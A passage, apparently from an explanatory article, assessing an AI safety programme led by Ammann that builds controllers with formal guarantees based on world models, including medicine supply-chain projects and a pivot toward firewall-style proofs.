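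The first projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. This work is useful preparation, but it does not yet show that a controller with a guarantee delivers more medicines or avoids more failures than an ordinary one. The energy and transport projects have not shown such a benefit either.

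Neither of Ammann's reasons for the pivot is a failed test of a world model, so it is not evidence that such models can't work. It does show how quickly an AI safety plan's assumptions about the AI industry and governments can become outdated. The pivot also moved the programme towards problems that can be handled with a less comprehensive world model. A proof about a firewall needs a model of programs, hardware and attackers, but that model can leave out most of what people do. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme is due to end.
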